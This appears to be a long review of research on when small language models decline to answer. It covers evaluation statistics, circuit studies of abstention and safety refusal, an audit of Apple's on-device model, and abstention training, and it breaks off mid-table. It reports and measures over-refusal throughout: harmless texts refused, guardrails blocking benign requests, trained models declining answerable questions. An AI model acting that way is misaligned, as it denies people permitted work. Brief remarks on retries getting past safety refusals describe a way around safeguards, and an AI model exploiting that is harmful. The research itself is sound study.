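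The number of prompts determines how small a change the test can detect. Suppose the new version, given 1,000 harmless requests, refuses 40 that the original answered and answers 15 that the original refused. Over-refusal has risen by 2.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 3.9. With 250 requests, the size of XSTest's harmless set, a similar rise would have an interval that includes zero. This calculation should group different wordings of the same question, as with OR-Bench's related prompts.

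Before the test, the developer should set a separate limit on how much each error rate may worsen. Under a single combined limit, a model could pass despite new medical errors if it also refused more bomb-making requests. The developer of a health advice app might accept a 3-point rise in abstention over-refusal but no detectable rise in flips when the user is sad.

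## Studies of model internals: what decides between answering and declining

A few studies have looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or declines. Comparing a model's replies before and after fine-tuning shows whether its refusals changed, but not what changed inside it.

A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B) and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the result. Both add their output to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every possible next word.

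A *direction* is a pattern in these numbers that correlates with some property, such as high confidence. Researchers often find one by averaging the numbers over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. A *circuit* is a small set of heads and MLPs that together produce a behaviour.

A pattern inside a model can correlate with confidence even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether the pattern affects behaviour, researchers intervene while the model runs, for example by adding the candidate direction to the model's activations or switching off the candidate circuit, and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. They need a random direction or a random set of components as a control, because any large enough disturbance can change a model's replies.

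### Declining as the default

Anthropic's 2025 account of Claude 3.5 Haiku describes declining as the default. When the model recognizes a person or thing, a "known entity" signal switches the default off and the model answers.

On this account, a model can make a confident error when the signal is active but the model doesn't know the fact. Suppose a model has seen Christoph Schlingensief's name often enough to recognize it but never learned his occupation. The signal would suppress "I don't know", and the model would guess. This would also explain why Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more often on invented artworks and papers than on obscure real ones, since an invented name should trigger less recognition.

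Claude 3.5 Haiku's size is undisclosed, so small open models may work differently.

### The commit-abstain circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched ten open models for the parts that determine whether a model answers or declines. The models have 3 to 14 billion parameters, and seven have fewer than 10 billion. The questions came from three datasets: KUQ, whose unanswerable questions have no known answer; SQuAD 2.0, where the supplied passage may lack the answer; and MuSiQue, where a document needed for a chain of reasoning may be missing. Half the questions in each set were answerable.

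They measured each model's inclination just before it wrote its first word:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{commit}} - z_{\text{abstain}}.$$

Here $z_{\text{abstain}}$ is the highest score among 17 words that usually open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and $z_{\text{commit}}$ is the highest score among all other words. A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched the full reply 97.6% of the time.

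The table shows results for the seven small models, averaged over the three datasets. AUROC here measures how well the margin ranks answerable questions above unanswerable ones.

| | AUROC | Abstention under-refusal | Abstention over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.72 | 31.5% | 38.9% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.82 | 23.7% | 29.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 41.1% | 24.8% |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 0.81 | 32.2% | 21.3% |
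| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.76 | 34.4% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 20.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.82 | 10.7% | 45.4% |

All seven models had usable information about which questions were answerable, but they still made many mistakes. The paper concentrates on models that answer when they should decline, but across all ten models, declining answerable questions was slightly more common (29% against 27%). Llama 3.1 8B answered only 1.6% of the unanswerable MuSiQue questions, but it also declined 74% of the answerable ones. On KUQ, declining an answerable question may sometimes be sensible, because the model may not know the answer.

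Because every head and MLP adds to the same list of numbers, the margin is roughly the sum of their contributions. In one example, Llama 3.2 3B was asked an open research question, whether simple tools and data sharing could improve the monitoring of multiple sclerosis. One MLP contributed +8.27 to a margin of +7.94. Without that contribution, the margin would have been slightly negative and the model would have abstained.

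To find the circuit, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate part a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (on). They adjusted the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, leaving the model itself unchanged. They repeated this twice, first while pushing every dial towards 1 and then while pushing every dial towards 0. Parts that stayed on despite the push towards 0 counted as "commitment-promoting", and parts that stayed off despite the push towards 1 counted as "abstention-promoting". Together these made up 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's parts, with a median of 5.2%.

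They attribute unsupported answers to timing. The running total of contributions leans towards answering through the first 80% of the layers, even when the model eventually abstains, in which case the total then drops sharply. When the model wrongly answers, the total keeps rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, and the correction that follows is too weak to reverse it.

The names of the two groups make this explanation look stronger than it is. The method sorts parts by whether they push harder towards answering on answerable questions or on unanswerable ones. In the paper's example, a part that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones is called "abstention-promoting", although it always favours answering. By the same rule, a part that did nothing on answerable questions and subtracted 2 on unanswerable ones would be called "commitment-promoting",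 although it never favours answering.

The tests of the circuit reflect this confusion:

| Decisions that changed, average of ten models | Abstain to answer | Answer to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| After removing "commitment-promoting" parts | 31.7% | 3.4% |
| After removing "abstention-promoting" parts | 17.1% | 7.8% |

Removing the parts that supposedly promote answering made the models answer far more often. The second row fits the parts' names better, but two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini, account for the whole difference. Without them, the averages are 9.2% and 9.5%. Amplifying the parts gives clearer support for the names. Amplifying the "abstention-promoting" parts to up to three times normal strength reduced under-refusal from 29.6% to 19.7% and raised over-refusal from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying them 100 or 1,000 times mostly returned under-refusal to about its original level,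 but such strengths are too artificial to show much about normal use.

The better-supported finding is that a small set of parts accounts for much of a model's ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Removing the "commitment-promoting" parts lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for removing random sets of the same size. A small classifier given the circuit's contributions made the right decision on 81.4% of test questions, compared with 69.2% for the models themselves and about 69% for the same kind of classifier given the contributions of random parts.

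Most of that gain came from fewer needless abstentions (over-refusal), which fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Under-refusal fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%, calculated from the published rates.

None of this directly tests why a model guesses Schlingensief's occupation, because Nguyen and colleagues studied questions with no available answer, not facts that a model lacks. In their account the model leans towards answering early on, which seems at odds with Anthropic's account, in which the model declines by default. Both could be right if unanswerable questions usually concern familiar things. For example, multiple sclerosis would trigger a known-entity signal whether or not the question about it had an answer.

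### Confidence as a cause of abstention

If declining depends on a model's confidence, changing that confidence should change how often the model abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 SimpleQA questions rewritten as four-option multiple choice.

Researchers first had each model choose among four answers, with no option to abstain, and recorded its confidence in its choice. Then they added a fifth option for abstaining and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. The less confident a model had been in the first round, the more often it abstained in the second. For GPT-4o, confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily a search could find relevant information.

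From these results they estimated each model's natural threshold, the confidence at which it abstains half the time. It was 38.4% for Gemma 3 27B and about 77% for GPT-4o. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, a threshold of 38.4% is right if an error loses 0.6 points, and 77% is right if it loses 3.3. The two models therefore behaved as if they faced very different penalties, though nobody had stated one.

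These thresholds are gradual. The fitted curve for Gemma, at average difficulty, is

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(C - 0.384)/0.18}},$$

where $C$ is its confidence. At 30% confidence, it abstains about 61% of the time, and at 60% confidence, about 23%. Confidence can't fall below 25% with four options, so Gemma's threshold is not far above a blind guess. The curve also fits individual decisions poorly. Its pseudo-R² is 0.084, on a scale where 0 means no predictive value and 1 a perfect fit.

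To test causation, Kumaran and colleagues took a direction from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions and added it to Gemma's internal numbers on 500 new questions. Gemma normally abstained on about 28% of these. Pushing towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and pushing towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the attempted questions was 59.2% with the low-confidence push and 53.7% with the high-confidence push. Per 100 questions, the low-confidence push gave about 30 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones than the high-confidence push.

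The experiment clearly shows that an internal signal controls abstention, but it is less clear that this signal is confidence. The 50 questions were sorted by how much more probability Gemma gave its best answer than the option to abstain, so the direction derived from them must partly reflect a preference for abstaining. A cleaner test would derive the direction from the first round, when Gemma couldn't abstain.

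Even if confidence drives abstention, it may be a poor guide to whether the model's answers are correct. Gemma's internal values just before it answered distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. The models' stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, but it helped predict when they would abstain.

A final experiment gave the models a confidence threshold for answering. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. With the first wording of the instruction, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Of 20 rewordings, 13 made it abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. The weak response to thresholds that Moon found in small models may therefore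 depend partly on wording, though those models also made little use of a stated probability that their answer was correct.

Kumaran and colleagues tested no small language models. The smallest model they tested, Gemma 3 27B, is almost three times the size limit for that category. The others were GPT-4o, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen and a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek. The researchers changed the internal numbers only in Gemma, so the causal evidence comes from a single model.

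### Where safety refusals come from

Some pretrained models refuse harmful requests even before developers train them to refuse. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to the pretrained and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the pretrained versions refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat versions refused 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests.

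The models may refuse because their pretraining data contained ChatGPT's refusals. Commenters on the post pointed out that developers may also have filtered the data or added synthetic text. But LLaMA 1, whose web data predates ChatGPT, still refused about half of the harmful requests. Refusal rates vary a lot between models and prompts. One commenter reported that Pythia 12B refused 13% of the time, and 100% of the time with a system prompt describing a helpful assistant.

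In Qwen and Gemma, the same direction controlled refusals in both the pretrained and chat versions. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism that was already there. The evidence for LLaMA 1 is weaker, and fine-tuning may have changed that model's mechanism more.

The fine-tuning method also matters. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three pretrained models in three ways: on example replies, on replies preceded by reasoning about whether the request was safe, and on pairs of better and worse replies (preference training). The table gives the safety over-refusal rate on XSTest and the share of StrongREJECT's harmful requests that produced a harmful answer.

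| | Pretrained only | Examples | Reasoning | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal, Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Over-refusal, Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Over-refusal, Qwen3 8B | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |
| Harmful answers, Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Harmful answers, Gemma 2 9B | 72.1% | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Harmful answers, Qwen3 8B | 33.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |

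Training on examples alone gave the worst results on both measures in all three models. Gemma with reasoning looks close to ideal here, but on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, it gave harmful answers 38.6% of the time, compared with 3.4% after preference training.

The table combines results from two graders. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged answers to harmful requests by their meaning, while phrase matching counted refusals of harmless ones. Phrase matching badly misjudged some of the hosted models in Jordan's screen, and it could easily treat a model that reasons aloud differently from one that doesn't. Part of Gemma's fall from 36.0% to 0.8% could therefore be a change in wording. One weakness of Llama Guard here is that it can label a useless reply to a harmful request as safe.

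Nguyen, Dras and Naseem looked for the components that cause refusals in models trained on examples, on preferences or with reasoning. They swapped components' outputs between matched harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama, an attention head had the largest effect after training on examples, but MLPs mattered more after the other two methods. In Qwen, MLPs mattered most after all three methods. Gemma's refusals depended about equally on many components after training on examples or preferences, but on a few MLPs, to differing degrees, after training with reasoning. In all three models, the refusal direction produced by training with reasoning was the least similar to the other two.

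These differences can't all be attributed to the training method, because preference training needed pairs of replies and so used a different set of prompts. The measurements are also somewhat unstable. Two runs of the same Gemma model gave different refusal results for 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and found that whether a model expresses a safety refusal also depends on the persona active inside it.

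### Whether abstention and safety refusal share machinery

None of these papers tests whether models use the same internal parts to refuse harmful requests and to decline questions they lack the knowledge to answer. Nguyen and colleagues treat safety refusal as a separate question, and the studies of safety refusal compare harmful prompts with harmless ones, so they don't isolate the effect of missing knowledge.

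Abstention and safety refusal may partly share a mechanism. The 17 opening words in the commit-abstain study include "I", "Sorry", "Cannot" and "Unable", which also begin many safety refusals. The last layers may therefore use the same parts to word both kinds of response, even if different parts make the decision. Results from LLaMA 1 also hint at an overlap. When Kissane and colleagues strengthened the refusal direction from its pretrained version, the model often claimed that it didn't understand or wasn't able to help. These replies resemble abstention, although the direction came from harmful and harmless prompts. However, LLaMA 1 was a weak model and sometimes just repeated the request.

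The warmth study suggests the opposite, since its Llama models appeared to decline fewer medical questions but refused harmful requests about as often as before.

A direct test would be to strengthen the abstention circuit in a small model and measure whether safety refusals also rise, especially on harmless requests that sound harmful. The test should use both written replies and multiple-choice questions with a numbered option for declining, because the model can choose a number without writing the usual words of a refusal.

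| What the two kinds share | Effect on written replies | Effect on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only abstentions rise | Only abstentions rise |
| The wording | Both rise | Only abstentions rise |
| The decision | Both rise | Both rise |

The reverse test would be to strengthen the safety refusal direction and count abstentions on unanswerable questions. Both tests need random controls and ordinary questions to check whether the intervention simply damages the model. Finding the same attention head in both circuits wouldn't be enough, since one head can have several functions.

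If the same internal process makes a small model decline questions it can't answer and refuse harmful requests, training the model to admit ignorance could also make it refuse more harmless requests.

### The missing test of character fine-tuning

The warmth study and Open Character Training changed models' characters without examining these circuits, and the papers on circuits did no character fine-tuning. Zhong and Li changed the persona only while the model was running, which may not have the same effect as training it in.

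Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model to start with because its commit-abstain circuit is known and versions of it trained on eleven personas are public. Finding the circuit took about 29 minutes on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, so repeating the search for each persona would take little computing time.

The margins alone would help show how a new character does harm. If it only makes the model more likely to answer, the margins should rise on both answerable and unanswerable questions, and the AUROC should stay near 0.81. A different threshold could then undo most of the harm. If the AUROC falls, the training has damaged the model's ability to tell the two kinds of question apart, and changing the threshold would not restore it.

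## An audit of a deployed model: Apple's on-device system

Researchers can examine the circuits inside an open model, but outsiders can study the language model on an iPhone only through its replies. In August 2026, Pandey and colleagues published an audit of that model, which they ran on an ordinary laptop through Apple's interface for app developers. The model answered most questions that rested on a false premise, and it refused to summarize almost a fifth of a set of harmless texts. The audit is a preprint under review.

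### What the audit tested

The model has about 3 billion parameters, and apps reach it through Apple's Foundation Models framework. Apple's own features use the same base model with *adapters*, small sets of extra parameters, each trained for one task. Other developers don't get these adapters, so the audit doesn't show how well Apple's own summaries work.

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Apple, 2025) gives scores for the general model, which doesn't quite match Pandey and colleagues' complaint that Apple benchmarks a private version nobody else can test. There is still a smaller gap between the version Apple uses in its main comparison with other companies' models and the one it puts on devices. The comparison uses a version with 16 bits per parameter, which scores 67.8% on the MMLU exam. Apple compresses the model to 2 bits per parameter for devices, which lowers the score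 to 64.4%.

The report also warns that the model "is not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge". WWDC Notes' *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models*, a summary of an Apple developer session, advises against using it for facts, mathematics or code. The audit's factual questions therefore test a use Apple advises against, while its summaries test a recommended one. But the warning reaches only developers, and an app's users can type any question into a text box.

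The audit used four sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Number | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia and exam questions | About 2,900 | Confidence and confident errors |
| Questions with a false premise | 110, plus 150 answerable controls | Abstention |
| Emails, news and technical texts to summarize | 310 | Faithfulness to the text and over-refusal |
| Trivia and school mathematics, answered freely | Separate tuning and test sets | Ways to detect errors |

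Three open models of similar size, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 3B, received the same prompts through a hosted service.

A false-premise question might ask about a property of something that doesn't exist. The model should decline or point out the mistake, and a program searched each reply for phrases that did so. If the model gave a substantive answer with a stated confidence of 80 or more, the program counted the reply as a *confident confabulation*. Factual answers had to match the reference answer exactly, apart from minor differences in form. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the summaries were faithful to the text. It agreed with a second judge model 88% of the time, but no person checked the verdicts.

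### Two failures in opposite directions

| | Apple | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident confabulation on false premises | 69.1% | 26.4% | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| Harmless texts refused | 18.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Confident wrong answers to factual questions | 67.9% | 66.0% | 35.7% | 54.3% |
| Summaries faithful to the text | 86.2% | 81.3% | 74.3% | 68.1% |

With only 110 false-premise questions, the 95% interval for Apple's 69.1% runs from 60.0% to 77.3%. The gap between Apple's model and the others is much larger than this interval. Some of the gap may come from how the rate is defined, because a made-up answer with a stated confidence of 70 doesn't count toward it. Apple's model never gave such an answer to these questions, but the others may have.

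Apple's model declined only one of the 150 answerable controls (0.7%), so it can't be a model that is cautious about questions in general. A single refusal rate would hide all of this. The next table pools the false-premise questions with the texts to summarize, using counts calculated from the published rates:

| | Apple | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises not confabulated, of 110 | 34 | 81 | 96 | 102 |
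| Harmless texts refused, of 310 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall refusal rate, at most | 22% | 19% | 23% | 24% |
| Mistakes, of 420 | 133 | 29 | 14 | 8 |

The refusal rates of the three other models are upper limits, because the first row may include some low-confidence answers. The four models look almost the same by overall refusal rate, but Apple's model made 133 mistakes and Ministral made 8.

The model's lead in faithful summaries may also disappear once refusals are counted. The interval around its 86.2% suggests that the figure covers only the roughly 250 texts it did not refuse to summarize. If so, it produced a faithful summary for about 70% of all the texts. That would put it third, behind Gemma and Llama, which refused none. The 70% figure would matter more to a developer whose app has to summarize every incoming email.

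According to the 2025 report, Apple trained the model on examples of declining requests for information that wasn't in an image. Questions about nonexistent things are similarly unanswerable, but the audit found little evidence that the model learned to decline them in text.

### Whether the model or the filter refused

Pandey and colleagues argue that one badly set threshold can't explain both the refusals of harmless texts and the confabulation, since a stricter threshold would increase the refusals and a looser one would increase the confabulation. They conclude that the model has no calibrated way of deciding when to withhold an answer.

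That assumes one mechanism controls both. False premises call for abstention, whereas the refused summaries were probably safety refusals and may have come from Apple's separate guardrails. If the guardrails blocked the 57 texts, Apple could loosen them without making the model confabulate more. The comparison with the other models would also be less fair than it looks, because those models probably had no filter.

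Apple offers a permissive mode for apps that transform existing text. Pandey and colleagues ran 304 of the audit's texts with and without it. The refusal rate was 18.8% without it and 18.4% with it, a difference of one text. They take this as evidence that the refusals don't come from a badly chosen setting.

The way the audit used the permissive mode may well explain why it had no effect. *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer's post on Apple's developer forum, cites Apple's documentation as limiting the mode to plain text replies. Guided generation, which forces a reply into a data structure that the app defines, keeps the default guardrails. *Content Tagging and Classification*, a guide for developers, describes the same limit. The audit used guided generation for everything except its tests of ways to detect errors. If that includes the summaries,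 the permissive mode would have changed nothing even if the guardrails had caused every refusal.

The forum post describes a small version of the missing experiment. A developer building a snooker app found that the framework blocked the request "Tell me about Judd Trump", a professional player. In permissive mode, the request worked with a plain text reply, but the framework blocked it again with guided generation. This is only one name on a beta of iOS 27, but it shows why the audit needs a run with plain text.

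It is unclear why a snooker player should set off the guardrails. Apple sorts sensitive content into 6 categories and 58 subcategories, which include controversial topics, and may also keep a list of particular terms for special handling. Either could flag the player for sharing a surname with a president.

Developers had complained long before the audit that the guardrails blocked harmless requests. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a forum thread that began during the testing of iOS 26, they report that the guardrails blocked news articles, including articles about someone's death, and questions about purifying water at a campsite. One developer found that the guardrails blocked questions about the capitals of France and several other real countries, but that the model answered the same question about the fictional Gondor and Westeros. Both kinds of question worked by the next beta.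 A member of Apple's staff apologized in the thread, said that the company was working to reduce false positives, and recommended the permissive mode for summarizing news, but warned that the model may still refuse.

That seems to have happened to a health app developer, who describes the problem in *Foundation Models*, another forum post. The app summarizes users' glucose and menstrual cycle data. It worked on iOS 26, but the model refused every prompt on the second beta of iOS 27. The error message named the model, not the guardrails, and the permissive mode didn't help.

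Both layers can therefore refuse harmless requests. The framework returns a different error for each, so an auditor can count them separately, but the 18.4% figure doesn't distinguish them. The forum posts show what kinds of refusal occur, but they can't show how often, since people mostly post when something has gone wrong.

### Confidence that hardly varies

On the factual questions, Apple's model had an average stated confidence of 98.8% and an ECE of 70.1 points, the worst of the four models. When confidence is nearly constant, ECE is roughly the average confidence minus the accuracy, so the model must have answered only about 29% of the questions correctly.

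That accuracy is surprisingly low for a model that scores 64.4% on MMLU in Apple's own tests. The audit used different questions, and its exam questions came from Global-MMLU, a multilingual version. Exact matching probably also marked some right answers as wrong because of their wording. All four models were graded the same way, which limits the effect on their ranking, but a model that tends to add extra words would still lose more marks.

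AUROC is more informative here, as Pandey and colleagues acknowledge. Apple's model scored 0.471 (interval 0.456 to 0.485), so its stated confidence was very slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

Different serving conditions don't seem to explain the ranking. The other models normally gave their most probable reply, and when Pandey and colleagues allowed some randomness, their ECE, confident errors and confabulation changed by at most 3.5 points. Apple's model remained the worst on all three. This test doesn't rule out an effect of guided generation, which may leave a model less room to dispute a question than free-form generation.

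### Whether users could spot the errors

A confident error does less harm if something about the reply makes the user suspicious. Pandey and colleagues looked for such signs in 3,019 short answers from Apple's model that came with high stated confidence, of which 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong. They measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging words, specific details and the stated confidence itself.

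They compared right and wrong answers on each feature with Cliff's delta. For every pair of one right and one wrong answer, this counts how often the right one has more of the feature, minus how often it has less:

$$\delta = P(x_{\text{right}} > x_{\text{wrong}}) - P(x_{\text{right}} < x_{\text{wrong}}).$$

A feature that separated the two groups perfectly would have a delta of 1 or −1, and a useless one would have 0. The delta farthest from 0 was −0.052, for stated confidence. By convention, a delta between −0.147 and 0.147 is negligible.

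A simple classifier that used all 15 features reached an AUROC of 0.548, and a more flexible one reached 0.566. Pandey and colleagues had set 0.60 as the minimum for practical use, and both classifiers scored significantly below it. They call this result indistinguishable from chance, but the simple classifier's interval of 0.525 to 0.571 excludes 0.5, so the visible features do contain a little information.

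They also claim that the errors of Apple's model are harder to detect than those of any other model they tested. Their figures contradict this for Gemma, whose AUROC was 0.542. Llama's was 0.591 and Ministral's 0.641.

Exact matching marks some right answers as wrong, which could make errors look harder to detect than they are, but the effect is limited. If a quarter of the 2,161 answers marked wrong were right and looked like the other right answers, the simple classifier's true AUROC would be about 0.56. Even if half were right, it would be only 0.60.

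The format of the answers matters more for how far the result applies. A short answer such as a name or a year has hardly any style for a classifier to use, and longer replies might contain more signs of error. Real users can also draw on their own knowledge, which none of the 15 features captures. Someone who has been to Canberra, for example, won't believe that the capital of Australia is Sydney, however sure the answer sounds. Pandey and colleagues did not test users, and they say their result shows only that the text contains no usable warning, not how much harm follows.

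### Asking five times

Errors that can't be detected from a single answer might be detectable from several. Pandey and colleagues compared four signals that need only one answer with a fifth, SelfCheck, that needs five. The figures below are AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Signal | Trivia | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Ratio of hedging to checking phrases | 0.543 | 0.590 |
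| That ratio combined with confidence | 0.555 | 0.598 |
| Length of the reply | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among five replies | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Length is somewhat informative in mathematics, presumably because harder problems take more steps, but not in trivia. The hedging ratio added no information beyond length.

The repair they propose uses the last signal. An app asks the model the same question five times, with some randomness, and shows an answer only if the replies agree closely enough. If the model calls Christoph Schlingensief a theatre director all five times, the user sees that answer. If it calls him an architect, a painter, a politician, an architect and a composer, the app says that it doesn't know. This requires no training and no access to the model's internals. It can't catch an error that the model repeats, so the user would still see "architect" if all five replies gave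 that answer.

On 103 factual questions, the repair raised selective accuracy from 42.7% to 82.8% and lowered coverage from 100% to 28.2%. The counts below are calculated from those rates.

| | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 44 | 59 | 0 |
| Agreement among five replies | 24 | 5 | 74 |

The repair removed 54 of the 59 errors but also 20 of the 44 right answers. Whether it helps depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the total rises from −15 to 19. If a wrong answer loses three points, which corresponds to Kalai and colleagues' threshold of 0.75, the total rises from −133 to 9. At a threshold of 0.9, where a wrong answer loses nine points, the repaired model scores −21, and the developer would do better to show no answers. The 82.8% accuracy is based on only 29 answers, so its 95% interval runs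 from about 65% to 92%.

The headline result comes from a test on 76 questions with false premises, where the repair cut confident confabulation from 75.0% to 2.6%, or from 57 cases to 2. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that withheld every answer would have cut it to zero. Judging the repair also requires knowing how many answerable questions it withholds under the same setting. The factual questions give a rough idea, since the repair withheld 72% of the answers there. Withholding the same share at random on the false-premise questions would have reduced confabulation to about 21%. The actual rate was much lower, so the five replies must have disagreed more often when the question had no answer.

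Generating five replies also takes five times the computation, which on a phone uses more battery and makes the user wait longer. The phone can shorten the wait by generating the replies in parallel, since they don't depend on one another. An app could also use the repair only for questions where an error would have serious consequences. Pandey and colleagues found that most of the benefit had appeared by the fifth reply. A developer can adjust the required level of agreement to trade accuracy against coverage, although the main results cover only one setting.

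An app could pass the 74 withheld questions to a larger model. According to Apple's *Foundation Models framework* page, the current framework also lets apps call Apple's server models and other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini. The app would lose the main attractions of an on-device model for those questions, since the user would need an internet connection and the text would leave the phone.

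None of this helps with the harmless texts that the system refuses to summarize. A developer in *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update*, another forum thread, reports that about 80% of refused requests succeeded when the app retried them with slightly more or less randomness. If this result holds up, retrying would be a simple remedy for needless safety refusals, but it could also get past justified ones.

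### Updates and newer models

Pandey and colleagues didn't record which version of the operating system they tested, a serious omission because Apple updates the model along with the system. In the same forum thread, developers describe a jump in refusals after version 26.4. One developer, who used guided generation to organize transcribed text, reported that refusals rose from almost none to about 30% of requests. If such reports are accurate, the same 310 texts could produce quite different rates a few months apart.

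Developers who adapt the model face a similar problem. Apple provides tools for training an adapter, which a developer might use to teach the model to abstain, but each adapter works with only one version of the base model. After an update, the developer has to train another one and repeat the tests.

Apple announced two successors in June 2026: AFM 3 Core, which again has 3 billion parameters, and a larger model with 20 billion. Apple reports that human graders preferred AFM 3 Core on 45.6% of text prompts and the 2025 model on 23.3%, which leaves about 31% without a preference. The graders considered truthfulness among other things, but their overall preference doesn't show whether the new model abstains more often on false premises or refuses fewer harmless texts.

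The larger successor won't replace the small model soon. According to Kundu, in *iOS 27's most advanced on-device AI needs 12GB of RAM* (2026), it needs at least 12 GB of memory, and the only iPhones with that much are the 17 Pro, the 17 Pro Max and the Air. The standard iPhone 17 has 8 GB.

The audit also leaves out harmful requests, so it can't show what Apple would risk by loosening the guardrails. *A First Look*, a 2025 test of the same on-device system by the security company CyCraft, did include them. It found that small changes to the prompt, such as capital letters for emphasis, measurably improved results, but that requests in technical language might still expose risks.

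Pandey and colleagues have released their code and prompts, so repeating the audit on AFM 3 Core should be fairly easy. A new run should record the system version, use both plain text and guided generation, and count the model's refusals separately from the guardrails' blocks. If permissive mode with plain text prevented most of the refusals to summarize, developers could fix that problem themselves, but if the model still refused, Apple would have to retrain it.

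## Trials of remedies: teaching or forcing a small model to decline

Pandey and colleagues tried to repair Apple's model by asking it every question five times, which multiplies the computation for as long as the app is in use. Training a model to say "I don't know" takes work from the developer once and adds almost no computation afterwards. Most trials of such training use open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and aim to teach abstention rather than safety refusal.

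### Training on a model's own mistakes

The best-known early method is R-Tuning, from 2024. The developer asks the model training questions with known answers, keeps the reference answer where the model is right, and replaces it with "I don't know" where the model is wrong. The developer then fine-tunes the model on these examples. If the model correctly names the capital of Australia but gets Christoph Schlingensief's occupation wrong, it trains on "Canberra" for the first question and "I don't know" for the second.

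Training a model to say "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong is difficult because so many examples share that one response. If the model gets 6,000 of 10,000 training questions wrong, "I don't know" is the target for those 6,000, while the other 4,000 have mostly different answers. A model that declines every question would match 60% of the targets. To do better, it has to learn which questions it can answer, but it may instead learn some other feature that the declined questions share, such as their topic or format.

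In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used R-Tuning to train Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of questions people typed into Google. They tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The original model got 81.7% of all the questions right, while the trained one declined 87.8% and got 10.3% right. The trained model was right on 84% of the questions it answered, barely above the original's 82%, so it was declining almost at random. On NQ, accuracy on answered questions rose from 41% to 57%, so the training did teach the model to recognize some of the questions it would get wrong when they resembled its training data.

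A different training set led to a similar failure. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, used R-Tuning to train Llama 3 8B on fill-in-the-blank facts. The model's share of correct answers on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, fell from 65.3% to 14.6%.

### Three rewards

Reinforcement learning lets a model try out replies and makes the ones that earn more reward likelier. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and an abstention earns $r$. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ points from answering, so answering pays only if

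$$p > \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

With $r = 0.2$, the break-even point is 60%. If a model is 70% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.4 points, so it should answer. At 55%, the expected score is 0.1, so it should abstain and receive 0.2. This is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule on another scale, but here it is used to train the model.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied $r$ for two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B. They used four-option medical entrance exam questions from MedMCQA and added "I don't know" as a fifth option.

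| Abstention reward | Break-even | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
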